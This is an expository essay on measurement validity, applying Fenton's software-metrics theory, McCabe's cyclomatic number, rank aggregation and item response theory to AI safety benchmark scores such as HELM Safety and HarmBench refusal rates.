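Fenton separates measuring an existing program from predicting something about the future. Prediction requires a *prediction system*, which is a mathematical model together with the procedures for setting its parameters and interpreting its results. Fenton and Bieman illustrate this with the Jelinski–Moranda model of reliability. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each fault causes failures at the same rate, 1/α, and that programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure. The average wait for the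 i-th failure, counted from the one before, is then

MTTFᵢ = α / (N − i + 1)

With N = 10 and α = 100 hours, the average wait is 10 hours for the first failure, 20 hours for the sixth and 100 hours for the tenth. But nobody knows N or α in advance, so the formula alone is not a prediction system. Someone has to estimate both values from the failures seen so far, then use the estimates to predict later ones.

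To validate a prediction system, engineers compare its predictions with known data from the environment where they intend to use it. They should decide beforehand how much error they will accept. Barry Boehm stated that COCOMO, a model for estimating the effort a software project will take, would be accurate to within 20% under certain circumstances. Some project managers found that good enough, but others did not. It is also useful to compare the system with a simple alternative. Fenton and Bieman cite weather forecasting in Austria, where predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's is right 67% of the time, and sophisticated computer models raised this only to 70%.

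Heron's 92% refusal rate is not a prediction system either. The estimate of 8 harmful answers per 100,000 queries is closer to being one, but someone would still have to compare it with the answers users received.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Some engineers rejected the line count as invalid because it predicted reliability or maintenance effort poorly. Fenton and Bieman reply that this is a complaint about prediction, and that the count can still be a good measure of length. They call a measure valid in the *narrow sense* if it is internally valid, and valid in the *wide sense* if it is also part of a valid prediction system. Wide-sense validity is stricter than El Emam's external validation, which requires a demonstrated association with an important attribute but can be carried out separately from internal validation.

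The opposite mistake is to treat a correlation as proof of what a metric measures. Fenton and Bieman imagine someone who proposes to measure obesity in inches. Height correlates strongly with weight in a large sample of people, but it is not a measure of obesity. Similarly, a metric for modularity (how well a program divides into separate parts) might correlate with development costs without measuring modularity. Fenton and Bieman want a causal model that shows how the two attributes and any other relevant factors are connected.

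Searching through many metrics without a hypothesis raises the chance of finding a spurious correlation. Five unrelated metrics give ten pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% level each pair has a one-in-twenty chance of looking significant by accident. Fenton and Bieman put the chance of at least one spurious correlation at one in two. If the ten tests are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is still too high to trust a correlation found this way.

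Fenton and Bieman doubt that engineers will find general rules for predicting reliability from the structure of code. Such predictions tend to work only on the systems whose data were used to set the parameters, and two programs can in theory behave identically despite having very different internal structures. Fenton and Neil (2000) complain in *Software Metrics: Roadmap* that traditional regression-based models give managers little help in analysing and reducing risk. They suggest combining fairly simple metrics in tools that cover different aspects of development and testing.

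### McCabe's cyclomatic number

In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed the *cyclomatic number* as a measure of program complexity. To calculate it, an engineer draws the program as a flowgraph, with a node for each statement and an arrow, or edge, for each possible step from one statement to the next. For a flowgraph F with e edges and n nodes,

v(F) = e − n + 2

Fenton and Bieman give the example of a short program that marks exams. It prints "fail" if the score is below 45 and "pass" otherwise, then adds "with distinction" if the score is above 80. The flowgraph has seven nodes and eight edges, so v = 8 − 7 + 2 = 3. This is one more than the number of decisions in the program, as in any flowgraph of this kind.

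The cyclomatic number is also the number of linearly independent paths through the program. This program has four paths from start to finish, but only three are independent, because adding and subtracting the edges of any three gives the fourth. (One of the four, which would print "fail with distinction", can never run because no score is both below 45 and above 80.) The cyclomatic number is therefore a valid measure of the number of independent paths.

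If we use the cyclomatic number to measure complexity, we have to accept what it implies about how complexity builds up. For example, two if-statements that each have a cyclomatic number of 2 combine into a program that scores 3, whether one follows the other or is nested inside it, because there are two decisions either way. People who find nested decisions harder to follow would consider the nested program more complex, despite the equal scores. Depth of nesting, a separate metric, is 1 for the sequential program and 2 for the nested one. Fenton and Bieman find it "extremely doubtful" that the cyclomatic number's rules for combining parts match people's intuitions about complexity.

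McCabe's related metric, *essential complexity*, is meant to measure how unstructured a program is, but it gives a thoroughly tangled program a lower score (6) than one that runs three small constructs in sequence (7).

Fenton had made the formal objection in a 1992 paper, *When a software measure is not a measure*. Melton and colleagues had looked for measures that preserve an intuitive ordering of programs. They required only that if one program is at or below another in the ordering, its number is no larger. Fenton pointed out that this is half of the representation condition and that the cyclomatic number fails the other half. A measure that assigns each program a single real number can't represent an ordering that leaves some pairs of programs unranked, but Fenton showed that a measure can represent the proposed ordering if its values don't have to be real numbers.

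The cyclomatic number can still be useful. Fenton and Bieman describe a Hewlett-Packard study of 850,000 lines of FORTRAN code in which investigators found a close relationship between a module's cyclomatic number and the number of updates it needed. The investigators recommended a maximum of 15 per module. McCabe had suggested that modules above 10 might be problematic, and modules above 20 were rejected for the Channel Tunnel rail system. The limits differ partly because setting a limit is a management decision. The Hewlett-Packard team, for example, considered cost and schedule.

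If modules with higher cyclomatic numbers had more faults, a manager could use the number to decide which modules to test first. But that correlation would not show that the number measures complexity. It might not even show that counting decisions adds anything to counting lines, since longer programs usually contain more decisions. Fenton and Bieman cite studies in which McCabe's metrics did no better than the line count.

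### Why one number cannot measure complexity in general

Fenton (1994), in *Software Measurement*, called the search for general complexity measures "doomed to failure". People wanted a single number that would indicate how hard a program was to understand, test and maintain, and often how reliable it was.

Fenton and Bieman use an imaginary measure M of people's quality to explain the problem. Suppose M must give A a higher value than B whenever A is stronger, and also whenever A is more intelligent. If A is stronger but B is more intelligent, M(A) has to be both greater than and less than M(B), which is impossible.

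The argument depends on programs ranking differently by how hard they are to understand, how hard they are to test and how reliable they are, as the long table of settings and the short nested routine do. If the three rankings always agreed, a single number could represent them all. Someone could still define complexity as a weighted total of length, decisions and nesting, but which of two such programs came out as more complex would then depend on the priorities of whoever chose the weights. The same objection applies to a single safety score when chatbots rank differently on different kinds of request.

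The argument leaves room for measures of narrower attributes, and Fenton recommended looking for those.

In 1988, Elaine Weyuker proposed nine properties that a good complexity metric should have. One is that adding code to a program never makes it less complex. Another is that two equally complex programs can differ in complexity after the same code is added to the end of each. Fenton and Bieman argue that these two properties belong to different ideas of complexity. The first suits complexity as size but not complexity as difficulty of understanding, because reading more of a program can make it easier to understand. They also cite Horst Zuse's proof that the first property requires a ratio scale and the second rules one out.

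John Cherniavsky and Carl Smith criticised the properties for a different reason. They constructed a metric that has all nine but is not a sensible measure of complexity, and concluded that lists of axioms may not work. Fenton and Bieman reply that Weyuker offered the properties as necessary, not sufficient, so the example doesn't refute them. It does show that the properties don't contradict one another as conditions on numbers alone, since a numerical function can have all nine. The conflict that Zuse found arises when the numbers also have to represent an attribute on a particular type of scale.

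In *Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation*, Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton (1995) argued that the properties used to define a measure should not restrict its scale type, and they rejected several of Weyuker's properties on this ground. Morasca, Briand, Weyuker and colleagues (1997) replied in *Comments on "Towards a framework for software measurement validation"* that this requirement was inappropriately restrictive and that Kitchenham and colleagues had misinterpreted the properties.

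The reply seems right about scale types, at least within representational measurement theory, because we should expect a property that describes relations between the entities to limit the scale type. Kitchenham and colleagues have a stronger case when they argue that properties written for complexity should not be required of every metric. A nominal metric, which only sorts programs into kinds, cannot satisfy a rule that uses "less than".

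### Three pairs of similar terms

Fenton used "internal" and "external" to describe both attributes and validation, and people who design experiments use the same words with a different meaning.

| What the words describe | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of a metric | The number represents the attribute it names | The number is related to another attribute that matters |
| Attributes of a product | Measurable from the product alone, such as a program's length | Dependent on the product's environment, such as reliability |
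| Validity of an experiment | The treatment caused the observed difference | The result holds for other people, systems or settings |

A program's reliability is an external attribute because it depends on the compiler, the machine and the user as well as on the code. A metric meant to measure reliability still needs internal validation. Heron's tendency to refuse harmful requests is probably an external attribute too, since we can observe it only when somebody sends requests, and the result depends on what they send. Showing that the 92% represents this tendency would still be internal validation.

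Defect density, the number of known defects divided by program size, is one metric for an external attribute that fails internal validation. It is the usual industry measure of software quality, but Fenton warns on his web page that it may reflect how severely people tested the program more than the program's quality. At Hewlett-Packard, it turned out that nobody had used some of the systems with no recorded defects after release. In another commercial system, of 1.7 million lines, users reported 481 faults in a year, or about 0.3 per thousand lines. One subsystem of 4,000 lines accounted for 80 of them, or 20 per thousand lines.

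A count of faults also does not show how often a program will fail. Fenton and Bieman describe data that Ed Adams collected on nine IBM products. About a third of the known faults each caused a failure, on average, at most once every 5,000 years of use. Fewer than 2% of the faults caused the most common failures, those that occurred at least once every five years. A team could therefore remove many faults and barely improve reliability.

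In AI evaluation, "internal validity" and "external validity" usually have their experimental meanings. Suppose an evaluator adds a filter to Heron and the refusal rate rises. The comparison has internal validity if the filter caused the rise, but not if the developer also updated the model between the two tests. It has external validity if the filter would have a similar effect on other chatbots or with other users. Fenton's internal validation is closer to what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is meant to measure. Fenton and Bieman write that a study has construct validity only if all its variables are internally valid. Nobody appears to have applied Fenton's distinction by name to AI safety scores.

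Meneely, Smith and Williams (2010), in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, separate what someone is validating (internal or external) from how they validate it (theoretical or empirical). Many writers confuse these distinctions, treating internal validation as theoretical and external validation as empirical. Researchers usually validate a metric internally by logical argument and externally with data, but they don't have to. For example, someone could validate a metric internally by experiment, asking a group of developers whether it captures how hard code is to understand and seeing whether they agree. *Validation in the Software Metric Development Process* describes a case study that tests the axioms of measurement theory formally and empirically.

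For safety scores, internal validation has to be at least partly empirical, because it relies on people's comparisons of chatbots.

### How much validation is enough

Fenton and Kitchenham (1991), in *Validating software measures*, contrasted their formal approach with the informal view that a measure is valid only if it is useful and practical. They accepted that usefulness was important but thought it almost impossible to test. Norman Schneidewind, by contrast, held that engineers should validate a metric by how well it supports the assessment, control and prediction of quality.

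Meneely and colleagues list six criteria from Schneidewind's work. All six concern the relation between a metric and a quality factor such as the number of faults. For example, the metric should rank components in the same order as the quality factor and change when the quality factor changes, and the relation should recur across projects. Critics took Schneidewind to mean that such criteria were enough to validate a metric. Kitchenham and colleagues objected that validating a predictive model is different from validating a measure, and Fenton argued that a valid metric may be inherently poor at predicting quality. But none of the critics rejected the criteria, and Briand and colleagues agreed that a measure that passes a theoretical test still needs an empirical one.

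Schneidewind's approach is reasonable if a manager only has to decide where to send the testers, but it is weaker when circumstances change. Schneidewind recognised that engineers validate a metric on one project and apply it to another, perhaps much later, with a different product and process. If they don't know which attribute the metric measures, they can't easily judge whether those differences matter. A developer who found that a safety score predicted misuse of one chatbot would have the same difficulty deciding whether to trust the score for its successor.

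A sound metric can also be collected badly, so the framework from Kitchenham and colleagues covers units, instruments and measurement protocols as well as attributes. Their example of a protocol is measuring a person's height from the feet to the head, not to the tip of a raised arm. A faulty tool can produce wrong values for a well-defined metric, just as a judge that misreads refusals can produce a wrong refusal rate.

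Cem Kaner and Walter Bond made a more practical criticism in 2004. They thought the literature on whether metrics measure what people think they measure was mostly formal and seldom in a form that practitioners could apply. They proposed plainer questions to ask about any metric, including what it is for, how the attribute naturally varies and what side effects its use is likely to have. They concluded that bug counts captured only a small part of what managers used them to measure. Their criticism is consistent with Fenton's account of internal validation, but it makes that validation look more like an investigation of a workplace than a proof.

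Meneely and colleagues looked for what researchers as a whole required of a valid metric. They examined 2,288 search results, narrowed them down to 20 papers, and extracted 47 criteria. The representation condition is one of them, along with a clear definition, a reasonable cost of collection, and resistance to manipulation by developers. Some of the criteria contradict each other, and none of the papers explicitly offers a set sufficient to make a metric valid. The review excluded books, and many of its sources date from 1987 to 1995, so it mainly covers the debate Fenton took part in.

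Meneely and colleagues attribute the lack of agreement to two philosophies about what metrics are for. In the *goal-driven* view, metrics exist to help people assess, predict and improve software. A metric that nearly represents its attribute is good enough if the project benefits, though it may be useless on the next project. In the *theory-driven* view, metrics exist to help people understand the nature of software, and one that violates the representation condition is invalid even if a manager finds it helpful. These views are the ends of a spectrum, and Meneely and colleagues often found both in the same paper. They recommend choosing criteria that suit the metric's intended use. By that standard, a developer who uses a refusal rate only to find prompts that need more work requires much less validation than one who publishes the same rate as evidence that a chatbot is safe.

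## Internal validation of a benchmark score

A developer who wants to publish Heron's 92% as a measure of how consistently it refuses harmful requests could validate the score internally in five steps:

1. Fix the entity, which is Heron with a particular system prompt, settings and tools.
2. Define the attribute, including which requests count as harmful and which replies count as refusals.
3. State an empirical relation between chatbots that reviewers can judge without seeing any scores.
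4. Test whether that relation puts the chatbots in order.
5. Test whether the scores put them in the same order.

If the chatbots can't be ordered at step 4, there is nothing to test at step 5. Perrier suggests that every measurement claim should come with a similar declaration of the empirical system, the numerical system, the mapping between them and the admissible transformations.

A model's name is not enough to fix the entity being measured, because the same name can refer to different systems at different times. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, put the same questions to one online service two months apart. The verdicts differed on 33.6% of the questions, whereas ordinary variation would have changed about 2%.

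### From a broad concept to a definition

Defining the attribute is harder. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that ties the term to observable things. *Measurement instruments* are the means of observing them, such as rubrics, classifiers and rules for adding up results. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

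Their main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, then looks in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics for patterns that make text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The definition might then be the number of times these patterns occur in a system's output. The evaluator decides only after this whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers should do the counting.

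Keeping the definition separate lets people who know nothing about machine learning criticise it. When Wallach and colleagues did this kind of work in industry, they learned that their definition had left out the pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". A separate definition also makes visible choices that would be hidden in a finished score. For example, adding up the occurrences counts a comparison to a disease the same as a comparison to an inanimate object.

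Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite two stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose crowdworkers had only a high-level definition of a stereotype. Each worker had to decide alone whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

For Heron, the developer might define a harmful request as one for help with any act on a written list, and a refusal as a reply that gives no usable help. A reply that explains what makes phishing emails convincing would then not be a refusal. The developer would also have to decide whether to put copyright infringement on the list. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, includes both requests for song lyrics and requests such as how to make a nerve agent, although the lyrics are not dangerous in the same way.

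### When harm domains disagree

Suppose the definition covers three domains, and reviewers who have seen no scores rank three invented chatbots, A, B and C, in each.

| Domain | Safest | Second | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A | B | C |
| Self-harm | B | C | A |
| Fraud | C | A | B |

The developer still needs an overall relation. "Safer in most domains" seems reasonable. By this relation A is safer than B (in weapons and fraud), B is safer than C (in weapons and self-harm), and C is safer than A (in self-harm and fraud). A score φ that represented these results would have to satisfy

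φ(A) > φ(B) > φ(C) > φ(A)

which would make φ(A) greater than itself. The reviewers made no mistakes, and their ranking within each domain is consistent. The circle comes from the way the developer combined the domains, and more careful testing would not remove it.

The more cautious relation "at least as safe in every domain" can't produce such a circle, but it leaves all three chatbots incomparable, because each is safer than each of the others in some domain. If the developer gives them scores of 90, 85 and 80 anyway, the scores rank them in an order that nobody observed. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) criticises representational measurement theory for allowing only scales on which every pair is ranked, and proposes adding non-numerical scales. Fenton handled unranked programs by dropping the requirement of a single real number, and that also works here. Giving each chatbot three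 numbers and comparing them domain by domain would represent the cautious relation exactly.

Circles like this occur in real benchmark data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge in 57 subjects that also records the time each answer takes and its length. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The paper reports circles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but the researchers were searching for them, so this doesn't mean that most groups of three models form a circle. Circles may also be less common in safety benchmarks, because more accurate models tend to be slower, whereas models that are good at refusing one kind of harmful request may well be good at refusing another.

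The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for voters in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. No rule for combining several rankings of three or more options can accept every possible set of rankings, always return a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare each pair of options without regard to the others, and also avoid letting one ranking determine every outcome.

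Averaging the ranks, for example, avoids circular rankings, but the order of two models can then depend on which others are included. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a group of 15 models tested on world history, Claude 3 Opus dropped from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's results had changed. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

Arrow's result requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and real rankings may be more orderly. Majority comparisons give a consistent order if the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each metric, results get steadily worse on either side of that metric's best model. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested. It might hold for some safety tests too. If chatbots differed only in how strict they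 are, the strictest would score best on tests of harmful requests and the most permissive would score best on tests of needless refusal. Majority comparisons would then be consistent, but whether the strictest or the most permissive chatbot ranked first would depend on how many tests of each kind the evaluator included.

### What weights repair and what they stipulate

Fixed weights always produce an order. Suppose each chatbot in the example gets three points for coming first in a domain, two for second and one for third. With equal weights, all three get 6 points. If weapons count double, the totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. If self-harm counts double, B comes first, and if fraud counts double, C does.

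Weighting the ranks removes the circular ordering, but the winner then depends on the weights chosen, as it does with a weighted total for program complexity. If refusal rates replaced ranks, the weights would set how many percentage points in one domain count as much as one point in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined safety score involves a choice about how to value different outcomes, and they ask evaluators to justify their weights.

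The weights can sometimes be based on evidence. If a developer knew how often users make each kind of request and how much harm a failure causes, the weighted total would estimate expected harm, and later data could show that the estimate was wrong. Without such evidence, the total can still serve as a policy for decisions such as which chatbot to buy, but a buyer with different priorities could reverse the ranking while accepting all the same observations.

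### The HELM Safety average

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, built it from five datasets and took the unweighted mean. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain harmful requests, AnthropicRedTeam contains attacks collected in red teaming, XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only look harmful, and BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that tempt the model to rely on stereotypes. Two language models judge the responses on every dataset except BBQ. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, retrieved these scores in November 2025:

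| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
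| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

If "safer" means "at least as good on every dataset", GPT-5 is safer than Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are incomparable by this definition, because GPT-5 leads on three datasets and Gemini on two, but averaging their scores still produces a ranking (0.98 and 0.91).

Ranking these six models by which is better on most datasets produces no cycles and gives the same order as their averages (before rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly ahead of Llama 4 Maverick). This counts in favour of the average, although several of the comparisons depend on differences of 0.01.

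Although the average weights the five datasets equally, HarmBench has the most effect on how the models compare. GPT-5's five scores add up to 0.72 more than Grok-4's, and HarmBench accounts for 0.58 of that. The other four datasets hardly separate the models, so differences in the average mostly reflect differences on HarmBench.

It is also unclear whether all five HELM Safety datasets measure safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a study by the research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 openly available language models, all released by March 2025, to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The researchers found two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, one of the five datasets, had a correlation of 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and almost none with the safety dimension. A developer could therefore raise a model's HELM Safety average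 by improving its ability to follow who did what in a short story.

Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that the leaderboard could not designate models as safe, because it does not cover every risk and does not cover any single risk in depth.

### Saturated datasets

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single attribute behind these scores. They used the psychologist Denny Borsboom's criterion that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Their candidate was *harmful refusal*, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests. It is a good candidate because developers train models to refuse such requests, although HELM Safety's creators did not propose it.

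Four of the datasets might measure harmful refusal: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest. Stewart and colleagues took the scores of 81 models from the leaderboard in June 2026. On all except HarmBench, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item, so these datasets are *saturated*. They may still measure refusal well in weaker models, but they barely distinguish these 81.

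Saturation can also break the representation condition, since two models may both score 1.00 on easy requests even when reviewers can see that one refuses harder requests more consistently. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues warned of possible saturation and called for harder benchmarks. The leaderboard is unlikely to change, since Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* ruled out new evaluations from June 1, 2026.

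HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67, was the only one of the four with enough variation to analyse item by item.

### Item response theory

Suppose Heron refuses blunt requests but answers the same requests when they come at the end of a long story. The stories might test a different attribute, or they might test the same attribute and simply be harder. Percentages alone can't distinguish these explanations. Item response theory can help, because it estimates the difficulty of each item together with the ability of each test-taker. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model i passes item j is

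P(pass) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, in this case its tendency to refuse. The item's *difficulty*, bⱼ, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its *discrimination*, aⱼ, determines how sharply that chance changes near that ability. A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes with probability 0.88 if a = 2, but 0.62 if a = 0.5.

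The simpler Rasch version gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing. In human testing that minimum accounts for lucky guesses, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge could have the same effect on a safety benchmark.

If the responses depend on several attributes, each model has several abilities:

P(pass) = σ(Σₖ aⱼₖ(θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ))

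The researcher can let every item depend on every dimension and see what emerges, or decide in advance which items belong to which dimension.

Item response theory can also separate models on saturated tests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted its one-dimensional, two-parameter version to six safety benchmarks. On their 1,000 items from AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet the models' estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The extra separation rests on very little evidence, because a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and 0.999 means one. Spagliardi and colleagues also assumed a single dimension, so their estimates can't show that there is only one.

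### Whether HarmBench measures one attribute

Stewart and colleagues tested that assumption. HELM Safety's two judges grade each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. This left 398 usable items out of 400. Of these, 199 are direct requests, which HarmBench calls standard, and 99 are contextual, meaning the request comes with a longer scenario. The other 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

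The first test examined the correlations between items. If a single attribute plus random noise explained the responses, only one pattern in the correlations should be stronger than chance would produce, but several were.

They then hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted various statistical models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual response. A lower log-loss is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693.

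| Statistical model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, dimensions left open | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, by harm domain | 7 | 0.255 |

The 0.470 deserves little weight. The Rasch version is a special case of the two-parameter version, so the latter should fit the training data at least as well. According to the fit statistics that Stewart and colleagues report, it fit much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed to find good parameter values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that such fits are usually unstable without extra constraints when there are many items and few models.

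A fairer comparison is between the best one-dimensional version, which had a log-loss of 0.322, and the version with separate dimensions for standard, contextual and copyright items, which had a log-loss of 0.258. The three-dimensional version had the lower log-loss in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067, even though it has fewer parameters. It typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 77%, compared with about 72% for the one-dimensional version. Going from one dimension to three also reduced the log-loss among Rasch versions, from 0.330 to 0.263, so the advantage doesn't depend on how the items discriminate.

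Stewart and colleagues preferred three dimensions to seven because the seven harm domains improved the predictions only slightly and required more parameters. They claim only that one dimension is too few, not that three is the true number.

Much of the separation comes from copyright. Abilities on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, while ability on copyright items correlated with these two at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never memorised a song can pass the item without any tendency to refuse. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items were much less aligned with safety than the rest, using a different set of models.

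When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the advantage of separate dimensions shrank but did not disappear. The log-loss was 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with separate dimensions for standard and contextual items, and separate dimensions had the lower loss in all five splits. The typical probability given to the observed outcomes rose only from about 75% to 76%. For many purposes a single score for the remaining 298 items would lose little, and a developer who removed copyright from the list of harms would come much closer to measuring one attribute.

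A one-dimensional model also predicts responses fairly well even when copyright requests are included. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a data page based on the same leaderboard, reports that a one-dimensional Rasch analysis reached an AUC of 0.924 on held-out responses. That is, a randomly chosen pass received a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure 92.4% of the time. This is compatible with the audit because a single number can sort most responses correctly and still miss systematic differences between kinds of request.

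### Comparing developers

If responses depended only on a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, two models with the same tendency would be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. If their chances of passing an item still differ by developer, psychometricians say the item shows *differential item functioning*. A higher overall pass rate for one developer's models does not establish this, since they may simply have a stronger tendency to refuse.

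Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability, so that each model was compared only with similar ones. Suppose that in band s, Aₛ OpenAI models passed an item and Bₛ failed it, while Cₛ Anthropic models passed and Dₛ failed, out of Nₛ models in all. The combined odds ratio for the item is

α = Σₛ(AₛDₛ / Nₛ) / Σₛ(BₛCₛ / Nₛ)

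A value of 1 means that the two developers' models had the same odds of passing. With so few models, some items will have values far from 1 by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no developer differences, recorded the most extreme item in each, and flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than 95% of those extremes.

They flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they matched the models separately on their ability with standard, contextual and copyright items, only one item was still flagged. Under a second method, which did not divide the models into bands, the same change reduced the count from 17 to 2. The original differences may therefore have arisen largely because the single score combines different kinds of request. If one developer's models are relatively strong on copyright and another's on contextual requests, models with equal totals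 will differ on individual items.

Caution is warranted because the separate ability estimates come from the same items under test, so they can absorb real differences between developers. The strict cutoff also misses smaller differences. About 20 items would exceed a looser cutoff by chance, but 94 did with the single score and 50 still did after separate matching.

Stewart and colleagues also compared models available only through their developers' services with models whose weights are public. The first group passed 78% of items and the second 51%. This gap was large, but it was spread across the whole test, and no item met the strict standard for differential functioning.

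The sample of 81 models limits all of these results. It consists of the models that happened to be on the leaderboard, and models from the same developer are not independent because they share training data and methods. Some entries are the same model in different configurations, such as IBM's Granite 4.0 with and without an added safety model. Such clustering can make developers look more different than they are.

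The judges are also language models, and a response they failed was not necessarily harmful. Kaiyom and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B partly because other candidates often declined to grade harmful text. On one difficult set of responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable grade only 73% of the time. HELM Safety sends HarmBench's requests directly, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to them and uses its own classifier as the judge. The responses might have a different structure under that procedure.

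### How far these tests reach

Both of Stewart and colleagues' tests check consequences of the claim that a single attribute underlies the responses. If the claim is true, one dimension should predict the responses about as well as several, and the developer should make no difference once ability is matched. A clear failure counts against the claim, but a pass would not establish it because other explanations could produce the same data.

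Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives an example in which two related abilities produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability together with something specific to each group of items. The correlation of 0.785 between standard and contextual items could therefore reflect either two tendencies that usually go together or one general tendency to refuse, and we can't tell which from the responses alone. Even a perfectly one-dimensional benchmark might measure the wrong thing, such as a style of reply that both judges favour.

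These tests also don't check the order that the representation condition requires, because none of them compares models without using the scores. Stewart, Fonseca Rivera, Spagliardi and their colleagues, and Ai2 all calculated abilities from verdicts on single responses. Spagliardi and colleagues found that the abilities ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. We should expect this agreement when both come from the same verdicts, so it can't serve as step 5. In the Rasch version, for example, a model with more passes always gets a higher ability when every model answers every item.

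Models may still have an order even if the benchmark measures several dimensions. If one model is more likely than another to refuse standard, contextual and copyright requests, any sensible ordering will rank it higher. Because the three abilities are positively correlated, this is probably true of many pairs in the audit, especially those with very different scores. The ranking is most doubtful for models with similar scores, which buyers and developers often most want to compare. An evaluator could also define harmful refusal as a weighted total of the three abilities, but that total would be a stipulated index.

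Testing the order would take a different kind of study, in which reviewers see two models' replies to the same request, without names or scores, and say which refused more fully or whether they were equal. The evaluator would check for cycles (A above B, B above C, but C above A) among models of similar quality, separately for each kind of request, before comparing the reviewers' order with the pass rates. With 81 models there are 3,240 pairs, or nearly 1.3 million comparisons across 398 requests, so reviewers could judge only a sample. A sensible first study would use HarmBench's 199 standard requests and a dozen models with similar pass rates. Those models form 66 pairs, which would be enough to show whether the reviewers agree on an order at all.

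## Whether benchmarks that name the same property agree

Until someone runs such a study, an evaluator can do an easier check by comparing benchmarks with each other. If two benchmarks' scores both satisfy the representation condition for "refuses harmful requests at least as consistently as", they must rank every pair of chatbots the same way, apart from random error. If the rankings differ by more than random error, at least one benchmark's scores fail to represent that order.

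Researchers usually measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between two sets of ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of either set of scores, so it is meaningful even for ordinal measures.

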